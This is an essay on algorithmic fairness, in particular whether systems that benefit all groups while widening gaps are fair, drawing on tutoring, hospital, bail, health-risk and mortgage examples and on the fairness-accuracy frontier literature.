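The broad policy produces more passes and a higher priority score. The targeted policy has a smaller gap between the groups and does better under minimax, which compares policies by their lowest pass rate. The broad policy gives group A 100 more passes and group B 50 fewer, so the targeted policy is better only if a pass in group B counts for more than twice as much as a pass in group A. The priority view gives extra weight to group B, but not that much here. Even if logarithms, which flatten faster, replace the square roots, the broad policy still scores higher, because pass rates of 65% and 80% are too close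 together for the weights to differ by a factor of two.

Group B's complaint about the broad policy is therefore that it misses out on 50 passes it could have had, which economists would call an opportunity cost. Group A could make the same kind of complaint about the targeted policy, which would give it 100 fewer passes than the broad one. Like the 50 students in Group B, those 100 students would fail without help.

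The complaint also holds only if the college could have chosen the targeted policy. One way to check is to ask whether withholding the benefit from group A would free anything that group B could use. Withholding tutoring usually frees hours that group B could use, but withholding an extra copy of a computer program usually frees nothing. If group B's students have jobs and can't attend more sessions, even the tutors' hours won't help them unless the college first changes the timetable.

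### A model that sends help to richer neighbourhoods

Hospitals face the same problem with case managers, the staff who arrange what patients need before they can go home. Rajkomar and colleagues imagine a hospital that has too few case managers and wants to prevent delays. It builds a model to predict which patients could leave earliest and sends the case managers to them. If living in a poor or mainly Black neighbourhood predicts a longer stay, the model will direct help towards patients from richer, mainly white neighbourhoods. The example is based on a real case at University of Chicago Medicine, where data scientists and the Diversity and Equity Committee identified the problem and wrote a checklist for building and using models.

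The loss can go unnoticed if the model is compared only with having no case managers. Suppose the hospital has enough case managers to help 100 patients a week, and each patient they help goes home a day sooner. The hospital used to divide this help equally between patients from richer and poorer neighbourhoods, but the model gives it to 70 patients from richer neighbourhoods and 30 from poorer ones. Both groups still do better than they would with no case managers, but patients from poorer neighbourhoods spend a total of 20 more days in hospital each week than they did under the equal split.

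The model could do all this even if its predictions were perfect. The mistake is in what it predicts, since the patients who will leave soonest aren't necessarily the ones a case manager would help most. Rajkomar and colleagues suggest equal allocation for cases like this, perhaps after adjusting for differences in how ill the groups are. The hospital would have a better defence if the early discharges freed beds that patients from poorer neighbourhoods were waiting for, but it would need to show that this happened.

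### When the number of places is fixed

Even with unlimited tutoring, group A's gain can hurt group B if both compete for something the college can't produce more of. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" in 1976 for things in fixed or nearly fixed supply, such as leadership jobs and beautiful landscapes. Most philosophers now use Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift's 2006 definition, under which a good is positional if its absolute value to the people who have it depends on how much they have relative to others. For example, a degree is worth more in the job market when fewer of the other applicants have one. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) compares the two definitions. *Priority and Position* (Freiman, 2014) gives the example of a race in which some runners start ahead of others. Moving every starting gate forward by the same distance doesn't improve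 the chances of the runners at the back.

Suppose a graduate program admits the 300 highest scorers among the college's 2,000 students. Scores in each group follow a bell curve, and group A's average is half a standard deviation above group B's. The college then introduces a system that raises every student's score.

| Result | Distance between groups | Places for A | Places for B |
|---|---|---|---|
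| Before the system | 0.5 standard deviations | 206 | 94 |
| Both groups gain equally | 0.5 | 206 | 94 |
| Group B gains more | 0.4 | 196 | 104 |
| Group A gains more | 0.6 | 217 | 83 |

If both groups gain equally, nobody is any closer to getting a place. If group A gains more, group B loses 11 places even though all its students have higher scores than before. This is the clearest case of a shared gain that harms the disadvantaged group. When the gap closes, group B's 10 extra places come from group A, so the change is a Pareto improvement in scores but not in places.

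The running example avoids this problem because the college doesn't limit the number of passes. If it graded on a curve and passed exactly 1,000 students each year, no algorithm could raise both groups' pass rates. Even without a limit, 450 additional passes may be worth less to students than they expect. Hirsch described how employers with a fixed number of attractive jobs screen harder when applicants are better educated, so people need more schooling for jobs they could once have had with less.

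Brighouse and Swift concluded that levelling down can benefit people when the good is positional. If the value of my education depends on yours, reducing yours makes mine worth more, so even someone who cares only about the worse-off has a reason to level down. Harry Brighouse's *More on Positional Goods* (2004), a blog post with the abstract of an earlier version of their paper, also mentions fair competition as a possible justification. According to the abstract, however, many positional goods also have other value, and an unequal distribution can leave some people with less of a good but better off overall.

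Tyssedal rejects the argument with an example of ten people competing for three attractive jobs, which go to the three with the most education. If the differences in education shrink but everyone keeps the same rank, the same three people get the jobs. If all ten have the same education, employers must choose some other way, and nobody can know in advance whether the people who had the least education will do better. Tyssedal considers the mere possibility that they will do better too slight to count as a benefit.

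This is convincing as long as students' ranks don't change, but changing one group's scores relative to the other's usually changes them. If the college lowered every score in group A by a tenth of a standard deviation and did nothing for group B, the program would admit 196 students from group A and 104 from group B, the same as when group B gains more. A lottery among all 2,000 students would give group B about 150 places, a substantial increase from 94. Levelling down can therefore get a disadvantaged group more places, but it is wasteful because students learn less and the number of places stays the same.

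Freiman argues that education can create jobs as well as help people compete for them, so levelling down might open five jobs to less educated people while preventing the creation of six others. In *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, Cass (2023) accepts that growth can help but doubts that every advantage of an elite eventually reaches the poorest, and notes that the supply of jobs may stay fixed for a long time. A better option than levelling down, which Cass also discusses, is to make relative education matter less, for instance by having employers consider only the qualifications a job requires. The graduate program could similarly set a qualifying score and hold a lottery among everyone who reached it.

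Learning also has value outside competitions. A nursing student who learns to calculate doses correctly benefits even if every other nursing student learns it too. Kotzee (2013), in *Educational Justice, Epistemic Justice, and Leveling Down*, criticises Brighouse and Swift for treating educational justice as a balance between positional and nonpositional benefits, and examines what follows from the nonpositional benefits alone.

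### Standing and respect

Some objections would remain even if the college had unlimited tutors and the graduate program had unlimited places. Relational egalitarians, as Hausman describes them, care about respect and about preventing some people from dominating others, and only indirectly about who has how much. Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, argues that research on fair machine learning has mostly neglected this kind of equality. Most researchers treat unfairness as an unequal distribution of benefits such as opportunities. That view explains what is wrong when a system costs people money, but not when it spreads stereotypes or ignores that a group exists. Kong argues that such systems are wrong because they reinforce a hierarchy of superior and inferior groups, and proposes a framework that includes both distributive and relational equality.

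Suppose the college displays its risk flags to everyone in the class. Group B's pass rate rises to 65%, but instructors begin to see its students as people who need rescuing, and classmates stop choosing them for group projects. Group A's 20-point gain didn't cause this loss of standing, and private flags might have produced the same pass rates without it. For a relational egalitarian, group A's gain is itself a problem only if it gives group A power or status over group B, for example because the college fills its governing board with its most successful graduates.

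Freiman thinks people can gain self-respect without anyone else losing it, because they compare themselves on many scales. A philosopher's standing depends on publications and a lawyer's on winning cases, and growing wealth allows more clubs, teams and professions in which people can do well. This is plausible for self-esteem but less so for what Cass calls civic status, a person's standing as a citizen. Doing well in a softball league doesn't make up for officials treating you as a lesser citizen. Cass argues that civic status is a relative position, so a society can't produce more of it or separate its value from rank.

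### Who decides what counts as a benefit?

Everything so far assumes that the system improves something worth improving. Kizilcec and Lee state this assumption explicitly: "the innovation is beneficial in general". Madaio and colleagues, in *Beyond “Fairness”*, say that much work on algorithmic fairness assumes this without stating it, and they see good reason to doubt it. People who make this assumption need only check that the benefits are fairly distributed, and may overlook demeaning treatment or the consequences of collecting data about students.

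For decades, researchers checked whether exam questions were equally difficult for students of the same estimated ability in different groups. They paid much less attention to how the tests defined ability, or to whether students wanted anyone to make predictions about them at all. Older tests included questions that assumed familiarity with polo, regattas and ballet. A tutoring system that taught everyone about regattas could raise both groups' scores on such a test and close the gap between them without teaching either group much of value.

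This objection is strongest when the developer chose the measure of success and nobody has checked it against anything students care about. It is weaker for the running example, since most students want to pass their courses. But to answer it, a college would also have to check whether students who passed could do the work in later courses, and what it did with the records it collected.

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, focus on who chooses a system's objective. They distinguish what the decision maker wants to predict from the outcome that matters to the people affected. An employer may want to predict productivity, while applicants care about income. Many fairness measures take the employer's goal as given and require only that the algorithm treat equally productive applicants alike. If the employer could predict productivity perfectly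 and hired purely for profit, its decisions would satisfy one common measure, however unequal the resulting incomes were.

They illustrate the difference with data on COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The score predicts reoffending, but the outcome that matters to defendants is time in jail. They estimated that if the scores predicted reoffending within two years perfectly, the system would pass the parity measure, but average jail time would rise from 53 days to 66 for Black defendants and from 29 to 43 for white defendants. These estimates depend on the strong assumption that, among defendants with the same recorded characteristics, differences in scores are as good as random.

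Kasy and Abebe also show how to work backwards from a decision to the importance it implicitly gives to each person. Suppose an hour of tutoring costs c, raises a student's chance of passing by e, and the college values that student's pass at ω. Tutoring is then worthwhile if

ω × e > c

If the college tutors a student whose chance would rise by 20 points and turns away one whose chance would rise by 40, it acts, perhaps without intending to, as if the first student's pass were worth more than twice as much as the second's. Choosing the broad policy over the targeted one likewise implies that a pass in group B is worth at most twice as much as a pass in group A. Calculating these relative weights gives students something specific to dispute, though it doesn't show whether the weights are right, and students might choose the same ones if they voted.

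### Paying back a debt

If group B's students are behind because somebody wronged them, they may have a claim on the college's help that group A's students lack. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) describes reparations as recognition, concrete relief and direct support for people who have suffered injustice. It cites a proposal by Davis and colleagues for "algorithmic reparations", which would put redress before idealism. *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* (2024) discusses a similar proposal that technology employers should employ equal numbers of men and women, even if this means explicitly discriminating against men. Supporters of that proposal appeal to the historical injustices that led to so few women working in the industry.

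Suppose unjust underfunding of group B's schools explains the entire 20-point gap at the college. Then the first 20 points of group B's 25-point gain only bring it to the 60% that group A already had. The other 5 points are a new benefit, compared with 20 for group A. A policy that narrows the gap can therefore look like one that gives out new benefits before correcting an injustice. The targeted policy looks much better on this accounting, because group B receives the 20 points it was owed plus 10 more, and group A receives 10.

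This argument depends on several facts about the past. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) points out that people must recognise an area of life as unjust before they can support algorithms meant to compensate for it, since they may otherwise see the algorithm as further discrimination. The college would also need a reason to think it owes the debt, either because it took part in the injustice or because it acts for a society that did. Group membership is also only a rough guide to who suffered.

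Even if all of this is true, the argument supports giving scarce help to group B first. It doesn't give the college a reason to keep software from group A if sharing it costs nothing and doesn't change group B's results.

### Help for one group that reaches everyone

The strongest case for welcoming the advantaged group's gain comes from designs made for a disadvantaged group that also help other people. Cities built curb cuts, the small ramps where a pavement meets the road, for wheelchair users. UTMB's *Day 8 The Curb Cut Effect* (2024) explains that people with strollers, luggage and hand trucks benefit from them too. Its second example is closed captions, which broadcasters introduced for people who are deaf or hard of hearing. It cites studies in which 60% to 80% of people regularly watch videos with captions, often because they are somewhere noisy or can't follow the dialogue.

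Angela Glover Blackwell, founder of the research and advocacy organisation PolicyLink, based an argument about equity on this "curb-cut effect" in 2017. In a passage reproduced in National Equity Atlas' *The Curb-Cut Effect*, she writes that opportunity "doesn't trickle down; it cascades out and up". On this view, a college should start with the students who face the most obstacles and expect others to benefit as well. If it rewrote its assignments in plainer language for students still learning English, many native speakers would probably find them easier to follow too. The native speakers' gain would take nothing from the English learners, and might make the college more willing to keep the new versions.

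Blackwell goes further in a podcast listed by PolicyLink, saying that "Helping one group does not take away from the whole." This is true of curb cuts, because one person's use of a ramp hardly ever prevents another's, and because people with strollers have much the same problem with curbs as people in wheelchairs. It is less clearly true of affirmative action, which *Stanford Social Innovation Review*'s Winter 2017 issue lists as another example in its summary of Blackwell's article. People sometimes see competition where there is none, but applicants to a program with 300 places do compete. If the program admits 10 more students from group B, it admits 10 fewer from group A. Society may still be better off, for instance because it gets doctors for towns that had none, but the applicants who would otherwise have been admitted lose something.

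The effect doesn't remove opportunity costs either. A city that spends its budget on ramps can't spend the same money on buses. The argument supports starting with the disadvantaged group, so it offers little support for designing a system around the advantaged group in the hope that others will benefit later.

### One goal, different kinds of help

Another argument for broad programs is that they last longer, because more people have a reason to defend them. Group B gains 30 points under the targeted policy and 25 under the broad one. If gains shrink in proportion to the budget, the targeted policy is better for group B only while it keeps more than five-sixths of its funding. A cut of a fifth would reduce group B's gain to 24 points, so a college that expected such a cut only to the targeted policy would help group B more by choosing the broad one.

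How likely this is depends on local politics. The economist Robert Heilbroner argued that American policy on poverty, health, housing and prisons was weak partly because white voters saw reforms as subsidies for Black people, and that the whole society suffered as a result. His argument suggests a danger for targeted programs in a divided society. But a broad program has to spend more to do as much for the worse-off, and its defenders may care only about their own share.

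Targeted universalism, associated with the legal scholar john a. powell, tries to combine the advantages of both. It sets one goal for everyone and gives each group the help it needs to reach that goal. The college might aim for a 70% pass rate in both groups and offer evening sessions for students who work and a refresher course for those who have forgotten their algebra. Both would be open to all students, but more of group B might need the evening sessions.

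With that goal, the college ends up with the targeted policy from the first table. Group A gains 10 points even there, so both policies are rising tides in the everyday sense, and the dispute is over how much of the help each group gets. Going by the two policies, each additional point in group B means 2 fewer points in group A. If that rate holds throughout, a higher goal of a 75% pass rate in both groups would need a budget about 21% larger. Without the extra money, the college would have to decide which group should fall short, and it couldn't use the shared goal to make that decision.

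### When progress depends on the majority's interests

The legal scholar Derrick Bell gave a less comfortable explanation of why shared gains are easier to achieve. *Brown v. Board of Education and the Interest-Convergence Dilemma* (Bell, 1980) asks why the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated public schools only in 1954, after Black Americans had been challenging them for a hundred years. Bell answered that their interest in racial equality "will be accommodated only when it converges with the interests of whites".

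Bell identified three such interests. Ending segregation would make the United States more credible as it competed with communist countries for support in the developing world. It would reassure Black Americans, including veterans who had fought for freedom abroad and come home to discrimination and violence. It would also remove an obstacle to industrial growth in the South. Bell accepted that some white people supported equality on moral grounds, but thought there were too few of them to bring about the change.

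The second part of Bell's thesis matters more for a closing gap. Bell argued that courts wouldn't grant an effective remedy if it threatened the superior social status of middle- and upper-class whites. During the 1970s the Supreme Court gave more weight to local control of schools, limited desegregation across district boundaries and required proof that officials had intended to discriminate. Bell saw these decisions as signs that Black and white interests were diverging again. White families had also left many districts that had to reassign pupils, and Black children in desegregated schools still faced separate classes, more suspensions and harassment.

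On this account, a college might easily adopt the broad policy and then meet resistance as soon as group B began to catch up, especially if the two groups were competing for the same graduate places. An advantaged group can gain in absolute terms and still object to losing its lead. Support that depends on the group's interests may also disappear when those interests change.

The thesis is hard to test because much depends on what counts as an interest. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, raises this question and observes that Bell didn't seem to count everything. If the satisfaction of doing the right thing were an interest, every reform that white people supported would confirm the thesis. Under a narrower definition the thesis could be wrong, but testing it would require showing whether foreign policy or economic growth made the difference in a particular case. Bell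 conceded that the evidence about the 1954 decision might seem insufficient.

Bell still saw value in shared gains. He thought poorer white and Black families had very similar needs, and that everyone would eventually benefit from a serious effort at racial equality. He recommended putting the quality of children's education ahead of racial balance, including in all-Black schools, partly because more white parents might then find that their interests matched those of Black parents.

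Bell's argument explains why the advantaged group may have to gain for a reform to be adopted, but it doesn't show that the gain is fair. If group A's parents would block the targeted policy, the broad one may be the best the college can do for group B this year. But group B then gives up 50 passes to get group A's consent, and the college should keep looking for a way to avoid that loss.

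## How can better prediction help every group and the disadvantaged group most?

Group B loses those 50 passes because the tutors have a fixed number of hours, but the college could use the same hours better with a more accurate system. The current system flags 950 students, of whom 200 would pass without help, and it misses 250 who would fail. Suppose a new system drops those 200 and flags 200 of the missed students, 80 in group A and 120 in group B. If tutoring works as well for them as for others in their group, 53 more students pass in group A and 67 more in group B. The pass rates rise from 80% and 65% to about 85% and 72%, and the gap narrows from 15 points to about 14. Forty tutoring places move from group A to group B, but the students who lose tutoring would have passed without it.

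Group B gains more here because the old system missed more of group B's students. If most of the missed students had been in group A, the same improvement in accuracy would have widened the gap.

### Disparate benefit

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) use the term "disparate benefit" for gains from better prediction that go disproportionately to disadvantaged groups. They think the largest gains in equity may come simply from predicting more accurately than people can.

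Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a landlord who can't tell which tenants will miss payments, so he asks everyone for the first and last month's rent in advance. This is a minor inconvenience for a wealthy tenant, but a poor family may have to move in with someone else or even become homeless. If the landlord could predict missed payments better, he could relax the rule for most tenants. Similarly, a lender who could identify reliable borrowers could offer them cheaper car loans, which would matter most to families who live far from jobs and good schools. Kleinberg and colleagues call these examples somewhat conjectural.

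Poor tenants gain more from better prediction because the crude rule harms them more, even if the landlord judges them as accurately as rich tenants. Better prediction can also help a disadvantaged group most when the existing predictions are less accurate for that group.

Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary city where Black and white residents commit crimes at the same rate and the police arrest everyone who does, but half of all arrests of Black residents are false. A Black resident with four arrests has therefore committed about as many crimes as a white resident with two. An algorithm that predicts missed court dates from arrest records, without knowing anyone's race, will overestimate the risk for Black defendants. If it knows their race, it can learn that each arrest is weaker evidence of crime for a Black defendant, and the difference in predicted risk between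 the groups disappears.

The correction works because the example assumes accurate records of who misses court. Knowing race wouldn't help if the algorithm predicted future arrests instead, since many of those arrests would be false too.

### A simulation of bail decisions in New York

The best-known evidence for disparate benefit comes from a study of bail decisions. New York law requires judges to decide on pretrial release based on the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court. Kleinberg and colleagues used five years of data on all New York City cases that continued past arraignment (a defendant's first court hearing). They trained an algorithm to predict this risk from the defendant's age, current offence and criminal record.

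They then ranked defendants by predicted risk and found that the city could detain 42% fewer people than the judges had without raising the rate of missed court dates. About 50,000 people spend time in jail there each year, so that would mean about 20,000 fewer. African-American and Hispanic defendants accounted for nearly 90% of jail stays, so they would benefit most.

Such a large reduction is possible because the judges detained many low-risk people and released many high-risk ones. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they implicitly ranked people arrested for felonies too high for detention and people arrested for misdemeanours too low. They also gave too little weight to defendants' past records. Some of the people they released were so risky that detaining one would allow judges to release several others without more missed court dates.

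The 42% comes from a simulation, however. If the algorithm would release someone whom a judge detained, nobody knows whether that person would have come to court. Researchers can't simply assume that the person would have behaved like released defendants with the same record, because the judge may have noticed something that the record doesn't show.

One way around this is to compare strict and lenient judges, provided that cases reach them more or less at random. Researchers start with the people lenient judges released and use the algorithm to choose whom to detain until the detention rate matches that of the strict judges. They know the outcomes of everyone still released, so they can compare these with the strict judges' results. This comparison makes the simulation more credible, but it can't show how judges would respond to an algorithm in court.

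Suppose judges detain 40% of group B and 20% of group A, and the algorithm cuts both rates by 42%. Group B's rate falls by twice as many percentage points as group A's, though its members are still twice as likely to be detained. Both groups benefit, because releasing people in group B doesn't require jailing anyone in group A. But not every individual benefits, because the algorithm would detain some high-risk people whom the judges had released.

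### What happened in court

Judges in New York City have used a new release assessment since January 2020. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the paper, helped develop it. According to the NYC Criminal Justice Agency, which administers the assessment, two independent research teams looked for the best predictors of court appearance in data on more than 1.6 million arrests between 2009 and 2015. The designers wanted to reduce detention and racial disparities while keeping court appearance rates high.

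ideas42's *Redesigning NYC's Pretrial Release Assessment* reports that in its first several months, the assessment recommended release without bail at nearly equal rates across groups: 83.9% for Black people, 83.5% for white people and 85.8% for Latino people.

Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City’s Pretrial Release Assessment* examined 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023 and found that the city's assessment tool recommended unconditional release in 88% of cases. It did so in nearly 80% of felony cases, according to Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025). Judges followed release recommendations about half the time for nonviolent felonies and less than a third of the time for violent ones, and their overrides widened racial disparities in bail decisions.

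A judge may override the tool because of information that the tool lacks, so an override isn't necessarily a mistake. But the simulation that showed a reduction in detention assumed that the algorithm's ranking would determine who went to jail. In practice, a tool can recommend release at almost the same rate for Black and white defendants while judges release them at different rates.

We also can't isolate the tool's effect by comparing these figures with detention before it was introduced, because New York ended cash bail for most misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies in the same month that judges began to use the assessment. The tool has kept changing since. In March 2026 the NYC Criminal Justice Agency updated the data on how often people return to court, as it explains in *Updating the Data* (2026).

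Even if judges had followed every recommendation, good predictions would not have guaranteed equal treatment. The Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) describes a risk tool, built only for research, that had similar overall accuracy across racial and ethnic groups. It was still more likely to wrongly classify Black defendants as high-risk than Hispanic or white defendants. If judges detained people based on that label, the tool could contribute to racial disparities.

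### When can errors fall for both groups?

Judges made so many mistakes that an algorithm could improve on their decisions for every group. Once a system uses its information well, further progress gets harder, and at some point the designer has to choose between accuracy and a smaller gap between groups. In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and Mu (2021) work out when designers face this choice and what their options are.

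They describe each algorithm by two numbers, e_A and e_B, which are the average errors it makes for groups A and B. An error can be any harm the designer chooses to count, such as a wrong diagnosis. One algorithm is better than another for every reasonable designer if

e_A ≤ e_A′, e_B ≤ e_B′ and |e_A − e_B| ≤ |e_A′ − e_B′|

with at least one of these strictly smaller. (The letters with a mark belong to the second algorithm.) The fairness-accuracy frontier consists of all the results that no available algorithm can beat in this sense. People who want the fewest errors overall, people who care about the worst-off group and people who care mainly about the gap will choose different points, but all of them should choose a point on the frontier.

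The shape of the frontier depends on the inputs, meaning the information the algorithm can use. Each group has a best rule, the one that makes its error as low as possible. Liang and colleagues call the inputs group-balanced if each group has a lower error than the other under its own best rule. If group A has the lower error even under group B's best rule, the inputs are skewed towards group A. This is likely when the information is better for one group, for instance because a hospital keeps more accurate records on its richer patients.

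Suppose half the patients in each group have a disease, and a test gives the right answer for 75% of patients in group A and 67% in group B, accuracy rates that Liang and colleagues use in one of their examples. A hospital that follows the test has error rates of 25% and 33%, and no other use of the test lowers either rate. The inputs are therefore skewed towards group A. The hospital can narrow the gap only by ignoring the test for some patients. Tossing a coin for half of them raises the error rates to 37.5% and 41.7%, and tossing a coin for all of them closes the gap by raising both rates to 50%.

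Now suppose the hospital adds a second test, which gives the right answer for 80% of group B and is useless for group A. When the two tests disagree, the old one is the better guide for group A and the new one for group B. The inputs are now balanced, and the hospital has better options.

| What the hospital uses | Error for A | Error for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test | 25% | 33% | 8 points |
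| Old test for half the patients, a coin toss for the rest | 37.5% | 41.7% | 4 points |
| Both tests, without knowing a patient's group | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Both tests, knowing a patient's group | 25% | 20% | 5 points, with A behind |

In the third row, the hospital trusts the old test in 78% of disagreements. Compared with using the old test alone, group B's error falls by about 3 points and group A's rises by about 5. Closing the gap still harms group A, but it no longer requires harming group B too.

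This is an instance of a general theorem. If the inputs are balanced, a smaller gap never justifies raising both groups' errors, because some other available algorithm would do at least as well on each group's error and on the gap, and better on one of the three. If the inputs are skewed, there is a part of the frontier where both groups' errors rise together. Once the designer has reached the rule that is best for the worse-served group, the gap can shrink further only if both errors grow. Liang and colleagues argue only that a person who cares enough about the gap could accept this, not that anyone should.

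In the last row, the hospital uses the old test for group A and the new one for group B, which gives each group the lowest error it can have. The only way to close the remaining gap is to raise group B's error from 20% to 25%, which does nothing for group A. Liang and colleagues prove that when the algorithm knows people's group, the group with the higher error has the lowest error available to it at every point on the frontier, so any further narrowing of the gap is levelling down.

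The practical lesson is to look for better information about the worse-served group before accepting worse results for everyone. Discarding information is riskier. Liang and colleagues also consider a regulator who cares about fairness but controls only the inputs, while a hospital that cares only about accuracy chooses the algorithm. If the other inputs are balanced, banning group membership makes things worse for every regulator, whatever weight it gives to fairness. If the hospital may use group membership, banning any other input that affects decisions also makes things worse for every regulator. If the hospital may not use group membership, some regulators may do best by banning another input entirely.

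A designer never sees the frontier directly and has to estimate it from a sample of people. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) provides methods for doing this and for estimating the distance between an existing algorithm and the fairest point on the frontier.

### Testing whether a better algorithm exists

An organisation accused of using a discriminatory algorithm can reply that it needs the algorithm to do its work well. In US disparate impact cases, the next question has traditionally been whether some less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, turn this into a statistical test. If a₀ is the existing algorithm and U its accuracy for a group, they look for an algorithm a₁ such that

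U_A(a₁) > U_A(a₀), U_B(a₁) > U_B(a₀) and |U_A(a₁) − U_B(a₁)| < |U_A(a₀) − U_B(a₀)|

The test starts from the assumption that no such algorithm exists. The analyst randomly divides the data into two parts, uses the first to build a candidate, and compares the candidate with the existing algorithm on the second. The comparison uses separate data because a candidate can look good on the data used to build it just by fitting chance patterns. The candidate has to pass all three comparisons, so a large improvement for group A can't make up for a small loss to group B.

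The analyst then repeats the whole process several times with different random divisions of the data and takes the median p-value (a p-value is the probability of results at least this strong if the starting assumption were true). To claim an improvement at the usual 5% level, the median has to be below 2.5%. The repetition is partly a guard against cheating, because an analyst who wanted to discredit an algorithm could otherwise keep dividing the data until one division gave the desired answer. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 14 attempts would make at least one false alarm more likely than not. It's much harder to get a favourable median by luck.

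A positive result shows that the search method can find a better algorithm. A negative result is weaker evidence, because the sample may be too small or the analyst may have searched in the wrong place.

The test can also account for practical limits, such as a fixed number of places in a program. Auerbach and colleagues needed this when they applied the test to a commercial algorithm that a large academic hospital used to choose patients for extra care.

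### Predicting illness instead of cost

Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues made that algorithm famous in 2019. The hospital automatically enrolled patients whose risk scores were in the top 3% in a program for people with complex health needs. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

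Obermeyer and colleagues trained new algorithms on the hospital's records that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of scores when the algorithm predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The developer of the commercial algorithm later worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost and health. Black patients had been sicker than white patients with the same score, and in the developer's own data on about 3.7 million patients, the new target reduced this gap by 84%.

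Auerbach and colleagues returned to the hospital's data in 2025. They had records on 48,784 patients, of whom 43,202 described themselves as white and 5,582 as Black. They trained candidate algorithms to predict chronic conditions in the following year and kept the share of patients enrolled at 3%. Like the hospital's algorithm, the candidates didn't use race. For each group, they measured accuracy by the average number of chronic conditions among the patients enrolled. Here are the averages over the seven rounds of their test.

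| | Hospital's algorithm | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions per enrolled Black patient | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| Chronic conditions per enrolled white patient | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| Gap | 1.4 | 0.25 |

The new algorithm did better on all three measures in every round, with a median p-value of 0.0001. Auerbach and colleagues also varied the size of the improvement they tested for, and found that the gap could shrink by 64% without reducing accuracy for either group. The largest increase in accuracy they could establish for both groups without widening the gap was 9%.

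The hospital could have objected that it cared about cost. When Auerbach and colleagues measured accuracy by patients' expected health costs instead, the test no longer showed that a better algorithm existed. The improvement depends on accepting that a care program should go to people who are sick rather than people whose care is expensive. I find that easy to accept, but it's a judgement about the program's purpose, which we can't settle with statistics.

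The table doesn't show a rising tide, even though accuracy rises for both groups and the gap closes. With the hospital's own algorithm, accuracy was higher for Black patients (6.5) than for white patients (5.1) because Black patients had to be sicker to get in, not because the algorithm served them better. The white figure rises to 7.4 because the hospital replaces healthier white patients with sicker people, some of whom are Black.

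Based on Obermeyer and colleagues' shares, changing the target from cost to chronic conditions would move 185 places from white patients to Black patients. Three percent of 48,784 patients is about 1,464 places. Black patients would get about 206 of them with cost as the target and about 391 with chronic conditions as the target. The share of Black patients enrolled would rise from 3.7% to 7.0%, while the share of white patients enrolled would fall from 2.9% to 2.5%.

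This reallocates places in the program, which is good if the program helps sicker patients more. It could improve the health of both groups if the white patients who gained places benefited more than the white patients who lost theirs would have. But neither analysis measured the program's effect on patients' health.

### When better prediction helps the advantaged group more

More accurate predictions can also work against a disadvantaged group, as in mortgage lending. In 2022 the economist Andreas Fuster and colleagues compared traditional statistical models with machine learning on close to ten million US mortgages issued between 2009 and 2013. Machine learning predicted defaults better, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than white borrowers to benefit from it.

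The researchers also simulated a simple credit market in which lenders set interest rates using these predictions. Machine learning made rates more unequal, both between racial groups and within them. Most of the change came from its greater flexibility, which lets it fit more complicated relationships between defaults and things such as income and credit scores. Only a small part came from using other information to infer borrowers' race.

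An invented example shows how this can happen without any error. Suppose a lender's old model gives 100 borrowers in each group the same 10% risk of default. A better model separates them as follows.

| | Lower risk than before | Higher risk than before | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 75 borrowers at 6% | 25 borrowers at 22% | 10% |
| Group B | 25 borrowers at 1% | 75 borrowers at 13% | 10% |

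The new predictions are still right on average for both groups, and they are more accurate for both. But three quarters of group A can now get cheaper loans, compared with one quarter of group B. Unlike a patient who gets a correct diagnosis, a borrower correctly rated as high risk may just pay more. Greater accuracy always benefits the lender, but it benefits borrowers only if the old model overestimated their risk.

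The fairness-accuracy frontier therefore can't show on its own whether better prediction helps each group. If errors are wrong predictions of default, the new model improves accuracy for both groups even though most of group B is worse off. A regulator who cared about borrowers would have to measure interest rates or approvals instead.

Better information about borrowers could have the opposite effect from a better model. Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found in 2021 that US credit scores were less precise for historically underserved groups, mainly because these borrowers' credit files contained less information. Some had taken out few loans, for example. Blattner and Nelson estimated that making the scores equally precise across groups would cut the disparity in mortgage approval rates by about half.

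The two findings are compatible because Fuster and colleagues applied a more flexible model to the same kind of records, while Blattner and Nelson considered what would happen if scores for underserved groups became more informative. A lender with thin records on group B can't tell which of the group's borrowers are reliable, so it may turn them down along with the others. Better records would let it approve the reliable ones. Likewise, in the hospital example, the second test changed the options because it added new information about group B. Both findings come from models of the credit market, not an experiment with real borrowers, so the sizes of the effects are less certain than their directions.

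### Eye tests without a specialist

The gains are clearest when a system's main advantage is its availability. Diabetes can damage the retina, so doctors recommend regular eye exams, but many patients never see a specialist. With autonomous screening, staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the eyes, and software gives a result without a specialist reading the images.

In 2024 Risa Wolf and colleagues published a randomised trial of 164 diabetes patients aged 8 to 21. They offered one group an autonomous eye test during a clinic visit and gave the other the usual referral to an eye specialist and information about why the examination mattered. Within six months, all of the first group had completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of the second. The participants were racially and ethnically diverse, but the trial was too small to compare the effects across backgrounds with much confidence.

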